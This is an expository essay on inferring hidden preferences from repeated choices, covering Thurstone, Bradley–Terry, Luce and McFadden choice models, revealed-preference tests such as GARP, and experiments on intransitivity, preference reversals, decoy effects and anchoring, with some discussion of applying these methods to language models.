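# Inferring hidden preferences from repeated choices, in people and in AI models

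## What repeated choices can and cannot show

Preference inference means working out what someone wants, or has in mind, from the choices they make. A market researcher can ask a taster to compare wines two at a time and, after a few dozen rounds, rank the whole set, even though the taster never compared some of the pairs. Recommender systems do much the same with clicks. Developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers, and since 2023 researchers have also applied the method to the models themselves by giving them long series of choices.

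All of this requires a target that stays the same throughout the questions, whether that is a ranking, a utility function or a single sought item. The standard formulas assume that such a target exists, but experiments are needed to test whether a given chooser has one. People and machines can lack a stable target in rather different ways.

### Preference, transitivity and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning an agent's evaluation of one thing relative to another. "Ana prefers tea to coffee" describes a preference. "Ana likes tea" does not, because it makes no comparison, and neither does "tea is better than coffee", because it doesn't specify whose evaluation it is.

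Most methods of inference assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A researcher who knows the first two preferences can then infer the third without asking. But preferences need not be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, and finds the boxes otherwise equal. Each choice has a sensible reason, but no ranking of the boxes fits all three.

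Many economists regard such a cycle as irrational, and their best-known argument is the money pump. A stamp collector whose preferences run in a circle, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes, can go round all three stamps for thirty cents and leave the shop with the one she brought. (The argument needs her to keep paying however much she has already lost, which is a good deal to ask of a stamp collector.)

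A utility is a number assigned to an option, with higher numbers for preferred options. Someone who ranks wine over beer over water could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 300, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters. Such numbers exist only if the preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or ranks them equally.

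Someone who prefers wine to beer may like it slightly more or much more. Economists estimate the difference with lotteries, for instance by offering a choice between beer for certain and a coin toss between wine and water. The methods described here mostly use how consistently someone chooses instead. An option chosen nearly every time is presumably more strongly preferred than one chosen slightly more than half the time. This inference is uncertain because a distracted person with a strong preference and an attentive person with a weak one can choose their preferred option equally often.

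Fitted utilities are scores that a researcher estimates from a chooser's answers. They are part of the researcher's model, and the chooser may or may not have anything like them inside, since the same software would also give scores to the two sides of a coin from a record of tosses.

How much this gap matters depends on what a preference is, and experts disagree about that. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and leaving out the mental side altogether, which would leave little gap. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory, which grew out of that proposal, "completely untenable". For him a preference is the agent's own all-things-considered judgement. One reason to agree with him is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student who chooses law over music may love music but expect to be unable to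 make a living from it, and an observer who attributes the choice to a taste for law would be mistaken.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) makes only the weaker claim that a language model behaves as if preference orderings had produced its choices, without saying what mechanism produced them. That is enough to predict more choices of the same kind, but probably not to predict what the model would do in a quite different situation or to determine what would be good for it.

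### From one choice to a rate

A single choice of A over B is weak evidence of a preference for A. The chooser may strongly prefer A, be nearly indifferent, or prefer B and have picked A by mistake. Repeating the question shows how often the chooser picks A, and a choice model converts that rate into a difference between the scores of A and B.

The usual model for pairwise choices, where the chooser picks one option out of two, is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to work on chess in the 1920s. It gives each option a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

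P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect about two dozen ways of arriving at this formula, from axioms about choice to the rules of playground games. It has an equivalent form that uses the logarithm of each strength as the option's score. With d for A's score minus B's,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

On the logistic curve, a gap of 0 between two options' scores gives a choice rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% for the higher-scoring option, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the choice rates the same.

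Suppose the true gap is 1, and a researcher who does not know this asks the same question n times. The standard error of the observed rate, roughly its typical distance from the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate of 0.73. With ten repetitions, it is about 14 percentage points. Observed rates from 59% to 87% are within one standard error of the true rate and correspond to gaps from 0.4 to 1.9, so the researcher can hardly tell a slight preference from a strong one. In about 3% of such ten-question runs, the weaker option will win the majority, and in another 7% the two will tie. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. With a hundred repetitions, it falls to about 4 points, and the range of gaps narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2.

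Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1 (a score gap of 1) and B beats C at the same odds, then A should beat C at about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Choices between A and B therefore carry information about how A compares with C, so a researcher can estimate a long list of scores without asking about every pair many times. The researcher can also test the model by checking these predictions against actual choices. If A beat C only 60% of the time, for example, the data would contradict the model.

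If an option never loses, its best-fitting score is infinite, because any finite score would predict an occasional loss. Hamilton and colleagues note that estimates are finite only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten one in the other. Ten wins out of ten are good evidence of which option ranks higher, but they don't set an upper limit on the gap between the two scores.

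Many systems show more than two options at a time. A subset choice is a choice of one option from a displayed set of three or more, called a slate. The psychologist Duncan Luce's rule extends the same strengths to this case by making the chance of picking an option equal to its strength divided by the total strength of everything on display. If A has strength 2.7 and B and C have strength 1 each, A is chosen about 58% of the time and the others about 21% each. A is still chosen over B at a ratio of 2.7 to 1, as it was when they were the only two options. The rule therefore makes the strong assumption that adding C reduces the chances of choosing A and B by the same proportion.

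### A whole ranking or one sought item

People use repeated choices to recover a ranking of all the options, with or without scores. They also use them to find a single item that the chooser already has in mind, such as a face that a witness remembers or the secret word in a guessing game. In a search for a face, the witness chooses which of two pictures looks more like the remembered face, and each picture's score is its resemblance to that face. The same formulas apply to both rankings and searches.

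Ranking a set of options requires much more information than finding one item in it. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs and about 3 × 10^64 possible orders. Even if the chooser never makes a mistake, identifying the right order takes at least 215 pairwise questions in the worst case. Finding one item among fifty takes six answers if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, and finding one among a thousand takes ten.

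When researchers use someone's choices to search for a specific item, such as a remembered face, they can also check the result against outside evidence, such as a photograph of the person. They have no such evidence for a taste in jokes, so they can test a fitted ranking only against more behaviour by the same chooser. They usually do this by leaving some choices out of the fit and seeing whether the scores predict them.

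### What has to be true of the chooser

Choices reveal a ranking or a sought item only under certain assumptions, which most applications leave unstated.

1. The target stays fixed while the questions go on. A taster who picks A nine times in ten before lunch and three times in ten after it comes out at 60%, a mild preference that she had at no point in the day.
2. Errors are independent. Someone who remembers the last answer and repeats it has given one answer ten times over, and the standard errors above are then far too small.
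3. The wording and the displayed set make no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a counterexample in Erna, a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take the apple if there were an orange as well. Her liking for apples need not differ between the two cases.
4. The chooser answers sincerely. Consistency is no proof of this, since a person who keeps up a pretence carefully will produce a very clean fitted ranking.
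5. Asking changes nothing. Some psychologists hold that people often construct a preference at the moment of answering, so that early questions may help to create what later ones measure. A witness who has looked through forty faces may no longer remember quite the same one. With a language model the researcher can at least open a fresh conversation for each question, so that no earlier answer is in view.

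Such assumptions are necessary even with unlimited data, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Suppose an observer knows exactly what an agent will do in every situation. The agent may want what it gets and choose well, want the exact opposite and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and simply behave that way. All three accounts fit the behavior perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that picking the simplest account does not help either, because these degenerate accounts are among the simplest available, and any sensible account has a counterpart with the opposite preferences that fits the same behavior and is about as simple.

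The same reversal works on a Bradley–Terry fit. If the sign of every score is changed and the chooser is assumed to tend to pick the option with the lower score, every predicted rate stays the same. Observers of a wine tasting would reject this description because of what they already believe about how tasters decide, which they could not have learned from the choices alone. People share many such beliefs about one another, but it is less clear that they are justified in holding the same beliefs about a language model.

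In practice, researchers state the assumption and proceed with it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from play in games, combines a utility function over outcomes with an explicit model of how the game will unfold. Even with the same utilities, a move can be worth more or less depending on how far ahead the player plans and what it expects its partner to do. If that model is wrong, the error distorts the fitted preferences.

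Experimenters have tested these assumptions on people for decades, often finding choices that don't fit a single scale, and more recently on AI models, with mixed findings so far. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that a single fitted ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, across seven language models and four kinds of outcome. Chawla and colleagues tested seven other models and found cycles that one ranking plus independent noise could not explain, even with the wording and order of the options held constant. These findings are compatible, because one ranking may predict most choices and still fail on those that form a cycle. To test the effect of the displayed set, Buchanan and Foster had models choose between investments in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). Moving an option, or adding a third that was plainly worse,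 could change how strongly a model favoured one over another, though the order mostly stayed the same. Sincerity is harder to test. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addresses it indirectly, by measuring choices that have consequences for the twenty models it covers, whereas much earlier work relied on what models state. Using a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier questions on the answer, but not the influence of the question itself.

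## 1927–1982: inferring a hidden scale or ranking from choices

Psychologists and economists developed separate ways to infer preferences from choices. The psychologists expected people to contradict themselves, and they used the rate of contradiction to measure how far apart two options lay on a scale. The economists usually had a handful of purchases and no repeated choices, and they asked whether a single utility function could have produced those purchases.

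### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, described in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that people do not always give the same answer when they compare the same two specimens again. He concluded that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time.

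In his model, the impressions of a specimen spread out in a normal curve around the most common one, which is the specimen's scale value, S. The standard deviation of the spread, σ, is small for a specimen that looks much the same every time and large for an ambiguous one. An observer who compares two specimens gets one impression of each and picks the higher. The specimen with the higher scale value therefore loses now and then, and it loses less often the further ahead it is. Thurstone's law runs this backwards, from how often a specimen wins to how far ahead it must be:

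S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. x₁₂ is specimen 1's share of wins converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. r is the correlation between the two impressions. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings.

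Some such assumption is unavoidable. If every pair had its own correlation, each pair would bring a new unknown along with its one observed rate, and no number of specimens would be enough. With a single correlation for the whole series, five specimens will do, since they form ten pairs and leave nine unknowns. Thurstone listed five cases, and in the simplest of them, Case V, the correlation is zero and all the spreads are equal. With the common spread as the unit, the law shrinks to

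S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂

If A beats B 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and A lies one unit above B. If B also beats C 76% of the time, A lies two units above C and should beat C 92% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 91% from the same rates. An experimenter would need a couple of thousand comparisons of A with C to tell the two models apart, so the choice between them rarely matters much.

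The assumption of equal spreads matters more. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens in which B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time. But the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B, because the impressions become more variable from A to C. Equal rates mean equal distances only if impressions of every option are equally variable, and checking this requires quite precise pairwise rates.

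The law doesn't refer to weight, brightness or any other physical magnitude, so it also works where there is no right answer. *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that the rates that go into it are not rates of correct judgments. Thurstone could therefore apply it to social values, and *The Measurement of Value* recalls how he used it to scale the seriousness of criminal offences. He called the scale an artificial construct and wrote that, if it had any physical reality, "we certainly have not the remotest idea what it may be like". But he thought the scale could be tested, because the spacing that makes the impressions of one specimen normally distributed should do the same for the others.

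### Strong stochastic transitivity

A researcher can test a whole family of these models without estimating any scores. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 70% and 80%, A must beat C at least 80% of the time.

Case V and the Bradley–Terry model both imply this, for the same reason. In each of them, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

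P(A over B) = F(s_A − s_B)

F is a rising curve that passes through one half at zero. If A beats B at least half the time, A's score is at least as high as B's, and the same is true for B and C. The gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps. Neither is negative, so the sum is at least as large as either. Since F rises, A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. This holds whatever the exact shape of F, so it covers every single-scale choice model in which the noise is independent and equally large for all options.

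The condition can fail when the noise is unequal. Suppose A, B and C have scale values of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. C might be a piece of handwriting that looks excellent one day and terrible the next. Under Thurstone's law, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, which violates the condition even though the chooser has one fixed scale. A violation is therefore good evidence against equal noise on a single scale, but weaker evidence against a stable ranking. A cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A is more serious, because Thurstone's model with uncorrelated impressions can't produce one with any scale values or spreads.

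### Luce's axiom and McFadden's derivation

Thurstone worked with pairs. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived his rule for larger sets by requiring that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Economists call this requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Luce's rule for subset choices follows from his axiom in a few lines, provided that no option has a zero chance of being chosen. Any one option can be given a strength of 1, and every other option a strength equal to its odds of being chosen over the first. Under the axiom, those odds are the same in every displayed set, so the chances of choosing the options in any set are proportional to their strengths. Because the chances add up to 1, each is the option's strength divided by the set's total strength. The rule is still widely used, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization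 of the Luce Choice Rule*, work out what it implies for real datasets, which usually contain neither every possible set nor every pair.

Luce's axiom leaves open what sort of chooser would behave like this. The economist Daniel McFadden gave an answer in 1974 that started from utility. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to find a practical way of putting the idea to work. Each option i has a utility v_i + ε_i, where v_i is a fixed part and ε_i is noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side:

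P(ε ≤ y) = exp(−e^(−y))

Suppose that option i's noise happens to be t. Option i beats option j if j's noise is below v_i − v_j + t, and the formula above gives the chance of that. Multiplying these chances over all the rivals gives the chance that i wins when its noise is t. Averaging over every value of t then leaves an integral with a simple answer:

P(i) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−K e^(−t)) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j e^(v_j − v_i)

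Multiplying top and bottom by e^(v_i) gives the logit rule:

P(i) = e^(v_i) / Σ_j e^(v_j)

This is Luce's rule with strengths of e^v. Henry Block and Marschak had already shown that some pattern of noise would reproduce Luce's rule, and Anthony Marley had a simpler proof that constructed such a pattern. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), McFadden adds that no other independent, identically distributed noise reproduces the rule. He calls the distribution Weibull, a name that now usually refers to a different distribution.

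The fixed part can be a formula based on the option's attributes, such as the price and duration of a journey. A researcher can then estimate how travellers weigh time against money, and predict how many would use a service that doesn't exist yet. McFadden's early applications were to urban travel.

The same equation can describe different kinds of choosers. According to the scientific background to McFadden's 2000 award, on the website of the Nobel Prize (2018), psychologists took each person's choices to be intrinsically random, while McFadden treated each person as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know. If 70% of recorded journeys are by train, each commuter might take the train on 70% of days, or 70% of commuters might always take it. Observing one choice from each person can't distinguish these cases. A logit model that fits a crowd well is therefore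 not evidence that anyone in it has a noisy scale, and testing for one requires repeated choices by the same person.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's rule goes wrong when two options are nearly the same, as Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. In Rodríguez's version of the usual illustration, commuters choose between a train, a red bus and a blue bus, and half take the train.

Suppose commuters split equally between a train and a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. If commuters don't care about colour, half should still take the train and a quarter should take each bus. But Luce's rule requires the odds between the train and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it predicts that a third of commuters will take each of the three.

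The problem arises because the model assumes that the noise terms are independent. Someone who dislikes the red bus for reasons the researcher can't see, such as travel sickness, will also dislike the blue one, so the two noise terms are correlated. McFadden and others devised models that allow for this. The nested logit model groups similar options, and the mixed logit model averages the logit rule over people with different tastes. According to the Nobel Prize background paper, McFadden and Kenneth Train later proved that a mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. McFadden and the econometrician Jerry Hausman also devised a test for the problem, which compares the model's estimates from the full set of options with those from a subset. If Luce's axiom holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically.

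McFadden takes the example of a bicycle, a second bicycle in a different colour and a pony to argue that any model that uses only average scores and ignores similarity will have much the same trouble, even if another curve replaces the Gumbel. A small change to his example also violates strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that half of a group of children prefer the pony to a plain bicycle, and that 95% prefer a bicycle with a bell to the plain one. On a single scale with equal noise, at least 95% should prefer the bicycle with the bell to the pony. But hardly any child who wanted the pony would switch to the bicycle because it has a bell, so the real figure would be a little over half.

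Every child in that story may have a fixed ranking. The majority preferences of a group of such people can even form a cycle. If a third of a group ranks A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the shares of choices that agree with each statement cannot add up to more than 200%. If all three were 70%, no mixture of rankings could explain them. McFadden gives the general form of this test and notes that a complete check becomes impractical beyond a few options. Passing the test doesn't identify the mixture. Rates of 50% on all three pairs fit both a group split evenly between two opposite rankings and a group spread evenly over all six. The same arithmetic applies to one person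 who picks a ranking at random before each choice.

### Samuelson, Afriat and Varian

Economists who study household spending seldom see the same choice twice, because prices and incomes keep changing. In 1938, Samuelson proposed a way to use the changing prices to infer preferences. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals a preference for the first. She should not then buy the second on a day when the first costs less.

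In 1967, Sydney Afriat found the condition that a whole list of purchases has to satisfy, and in 1982 Hal Varian gave it its usual form, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Andrews (2026) states it as follows in *Revealed Rationality*. A purchased basket is directly revealed preferred to every basket that cost no more at the time. It is revealed preferred to any basket it can be linked to by a chain of such comparisons. GARP holds if, whenever basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, the shopper never bought y when x would have cost strictly less.

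A shopper buys only bread and milk. On Monday a loaf costs 2 coins and a pint of milk costs 1, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 pints for 10 coins. On Friday a loaf costs 1 coin and a pint costs 2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 pints, also for 10 coins. Friday's basket would have cost 8 coins on Monday, and Monday's would have cost 8 on Friday. Each day she could have bought the other basket for 2 coins less than she spent, so her choices violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). No utility function on which more of both goods is always better is consistent with both purchases.

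If she had bought each basket on the other day, each would have cost 8 coins and the alternative 10, and GARP would hold. Afriat proved that whenever GARP holds, some utility function explains all the purchases. One such function here is the smaller of 2b + m and b + 2m, where b is the number of loaves and m the number of pints. On Monday, no basket she could buy with 8 coins scores above 8, and her 2 loaves and 4 pints score exactly 8. The function b × m explains the purchases equally well, so they show that she could be maximizing a utility function, but not which one.

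Afriat's proof gives every purchase t a utility u_t and a positive weight λ_t, roughly the value of one more coin on that day. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t)

For the shopper who violated GARP, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. Monday's and Friday's baskets would each need a higher utility than the other, so no numbers work. When numbers do exist, they give a utility function that is continuous, always increases with more goods, and is concave (in effect, a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either).

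A household whose income doubles every year while prices hardly move will pass GARP whatever it buys, because it can afford all its old baskets and could never have afforded the new ones before. The shopper, on the other hand, may fail because she no longer likes bread by Friday. GARP tests for one unchanging utility function, so a violation cannot show whether her tastes changed or she chose badly.

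### Scoring how nearly choices fit

GARP doesn't allow for noise, so one careless purchase in a hundred can fail it. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the failure is. Every budget is shrunk by the same fraction when working out what the shopper could have afforded, until the contradiction disappears, and the CCEI is the fraction of the budget that remains. In the bread and milk example, each rejected basket costs 8 of the 10 coins spent. Once the budgets fall below 80% of their original size, neither basket reveals a preference over the other, so the CCEI is 0.8. One interpretation is that her inconsistency wasted up to a fifth of her money.

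Andrews notes that if a rejected basket costs exactly what the shopper spent, the CCEI can be 1 even though GARP fails. He proves that randomly drawn prices avoid this problem, provided that the chooser always spends the whole budget and decides each purchase separately. Other economists prefer to measure how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. A trader who bought each of her two baskets at the prices where it costs 8 coins, and sold it to her at the prices where she pays 10, would make 4 coins on her total spending of 20. This measure is positive exactly when GARP fails, but it can jump after a tiny change in what she buys.

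Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, scored 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 choices on a computer about how to divide a budget between two accounts. Only one account would pay out, and both were equally likely to be the one that did. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. The average CCEI was 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. Younger, richer and better-educated people tended to score higher. A score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, and the relationship held after controlling for income, education and other factors. This suggests that the score reflects something about how people decide outside the laboratory, though a correlation cannot establish that inconsistency made anyone poorer. The score also does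 not measure whether choices are wise, and this limit applies to the language models that economists have now given the same kind of test.

### The objection from beliefs

Choices depend on beliefs, as with the student who picked law over music. Philosophers such as Hausman therefore conclude that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. The bread and milk shopper may have had the same tastes all week, but thought on Monday that the milk was about to go sour and on Friday that it was fresh. In that case, her two purchases would not contradict each other.

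Amartya Sen showed in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that the displayed options can change those beliefs. A man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but he would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered him tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses his choice between tea and home only because he learns something about his host, yet the reversal violates Luce's axiom and most definitions of consistency.

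Economists have several replies to this objection. Those who stay closest to Samuelson follow his proposal to leave mental states out of their theory. They avoid the objection by giving up the claim it was aimed at, but they can then say little about choices made on new information. Experimenters can instead control what people believe. Choi and colleagues told their participants the odds, which helps as long as the participants believed them.

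A more ambitious answer is to infer beliefs and utilities together. Andrews describes a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) about people who buy claims that pay money only in some states of the world, for example if it rains. The theorem gives a condition that the purchases meet if and only if some set of probabilities and some concave utility for money would explain them all. An observer can check this condition without knowing the buyer's beliefs.

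The method assumes that money is worth the same to the chooser in every state. An ice-cream seller who buys claims that pay out when it rains may expect rain, or she may expect sunshine but want money in case it rains and nobody buys ice cream. If money may be worth more to her in the rain, an observer can't tell which from her purchases alone. The economists' reply therefore works only under an assumption about the chooser that has to be justified by something other than her choices.

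## 1969–2017: people whose choices depend on how they are asked

Economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that a person's answers all come from the same preferences. From the late 1960s, psychologists tried to disprove this by presenting the same options in different ways and looking for answers that no single set of preferences could have produced.

### Tversky's gambles

By 1969 at least seven studies had looked for cycles in people's preferences, and none had found a convincing one. The psychologist Amos Tversky suspected that the studies had offered people the wrong options. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) he designed options that would produce a cycle in anyone who used a certain shortcut. His example was an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. If two applicants score within three points of each other,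 she takes the more experienced one; otherwise she takes the one with the higher score. In a long enough line of applicants, each scoring slightly higher and having slightly less experience than the one before, she prefers every applicant to the next but prefers the last to the first.

Tversky used five gambles, labeled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24, so e offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He printed the payoffs as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, which differed by 15 degrees between neighboring gambles. He expected some people to ignore this small difference and choose the higher payoff, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e.

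Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers leaned that way. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose from each pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make their earlier answers harder to remember. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Unequal noise on a single scale can't explain a cycle like this. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the result was significant at the 5% level in Tversky's test. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

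He had used a screening test to pick participants who seemed likely to show such cycles, and he did not claim that the cycles are common. Of 36 other students, 13 met the test with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability between gambles.

The shortcut ignores information, but a chooser can use all the information and still go round in a circle. Tversky considered people who compare two options x and y one attribute at a time, weigh each difference, and add up the results. Such a person prefers x to y if

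Σ_i φ_i(u_i(x) − u_i(y)) > 0

where u_i is the value of attribute i and φ_i converts a difference on that attribute into an advantage. He proved that with three or more attributes this rule guarantees transitivity only if every φ_i is a straight line, so that a difference twice as large counts exactly twice as much. With two attributes, the two curves must have the same shape apart from a change of unit. Suppose that a payoff advantage of n steps counts for 2n and a probability advantage of n steps counts for n². Between neighbours payoff wins by 2 to 1, and between a and e probability wins by 16 to 8. Psychologists still argue over which account is right, and Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare accounts in which people trade attributes off with accounts in which they don't.

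### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Unlike Tversky, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) varied the question rather than the options in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people two bets with about the same expected value: a safe bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a large win. People first chose which bet they would rather play and later named a price for each.

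One student chose a 35 in 36 chance of 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times he was asked. (Each bet also carried a small loss.) In the same session he priced the first bet at 400 points every time and the second at 500, 650 and 550, so his prices ranked the bets in the opposite order from his choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded these answers with the transcript of his interview. He answered both kinds of question consistently, so repeating them would not have exposed a careless slip.

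Other people did the same. In the first experiment, 173 students made imaginary bets. When they chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. In a third experiment, in which 14 students played for real winnings on a roulette wheel, the figures were 56% and 11%. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

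Could noise alone have done this? Suppose that a share p of answers come from a true preference for the safe bet, and that people make random errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both times, d the share in which the long shot wins both times, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

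p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The left side can't exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits any of them exactly. The closest fit is p = 0.5, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, but they were far from equally common in the experiments.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. The relative size of the possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not their prices, while the relative size of the possible wins affected prices but not choices.

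Eleven of the students in the roulette experiment were then told that their answers were inconsistent. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained how to use them as a money pump, by selling them the long shot at their own price, getting them to swap it for the safe bet, and buying the safe bet back for less. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

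Economists had reason to hope that the effect came from careless answers to unimportant questions. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments by David Grether and Charles Plott, who openly aimed to discredit the psychologists' work as far as it applied to economics. They listed possible explanations for the effect, including poor incentives, confusion and the participants' suspicion of psychologists, and tried to rule them out. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% reversed when they received a flat fee, and 70% reversed when their answers affected what they earned.

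Practice has reduced preference reversals more than monetary incentives have. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, varied repetition, feedback and market trading, and Collins and James (2015) credit these changes with reducing the number of reversals. Plott took such results to mean that people discover their preferences with experience. If so, an early answer would be a poor measurement of a real preference.

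Preference reversals might also be cycles like those Tversky had found. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this in *The causes of preference reversal* by adding a sum of cash to the comparison. Suppose someone prices the long shot above $4 but, offered a straight choice, takes $4 in cash over the bet. Her price contradicts her choice even if there is no cycle among the two bets and the cash. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpriced long shots alone, and only about a tenth were true cycles. Most reversals therefore came from a failure of what psychologists call procedure invariance, the assumption that pricing and choosing measure the same thing.

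### A third option that nobody wants

Using only choices would not solve this problem, because choices also depend on which other options are shown. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports an experiment in which 153 business students made choices among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, films and television sets. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of only 40. The decoy was plainly worse than the first beer but not the second, which cost more.

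Adding a decoy raised the share of choices going to the option that beat it by 9 percentage points on average, though only about 2% of choices went to the decoy itself. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%. The most effective decoys scored even lower than the favoured option on its weak attribute, which extended the range of that attribute. Perhaps they worked because a 20-point gap in quality looks smaller when the list includes something worse.

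Under Luce's rule, the models with correlated noise, or a mixture of rankings, adding a new option cannot increase another option's share. Any ranking that puts A first among three options also puts A first when one of the others is removed. So a decoy should not have increased another option's share among the students, however many different rankings they had.

The effect was weaker when Huber and colleagues brought 93 of the students back two weeks later and removed the decoys. The favoured options' share fell by only 3 points, which the team attributed to students repeating their earlier answers. Later marketing experiments mostly failed to find the effect when people tasted the drinks or judged hotel rooms from photographs. Decoys seem to work best when options are described by lists of numbers, as they are in many preference experiments.

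### Orderly prices with an arbitrary level

Consistent answers can also mislead researchers, and without the warning that inconsistent answers provide. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked 55 MBA students whether they would buy each of several products at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

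In another experiment in the same paper, people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Again an arbitrary first number shifted the payments up or down, but people still asked for more money to hear longer noises. Hearing more of the noise did not remove the effect, which counts against Plott's idea that experience uncovers the real preference. An economist who saw only one group's answers could draw a smooth demand curve from them, with no sign that a different first number would have moved it.

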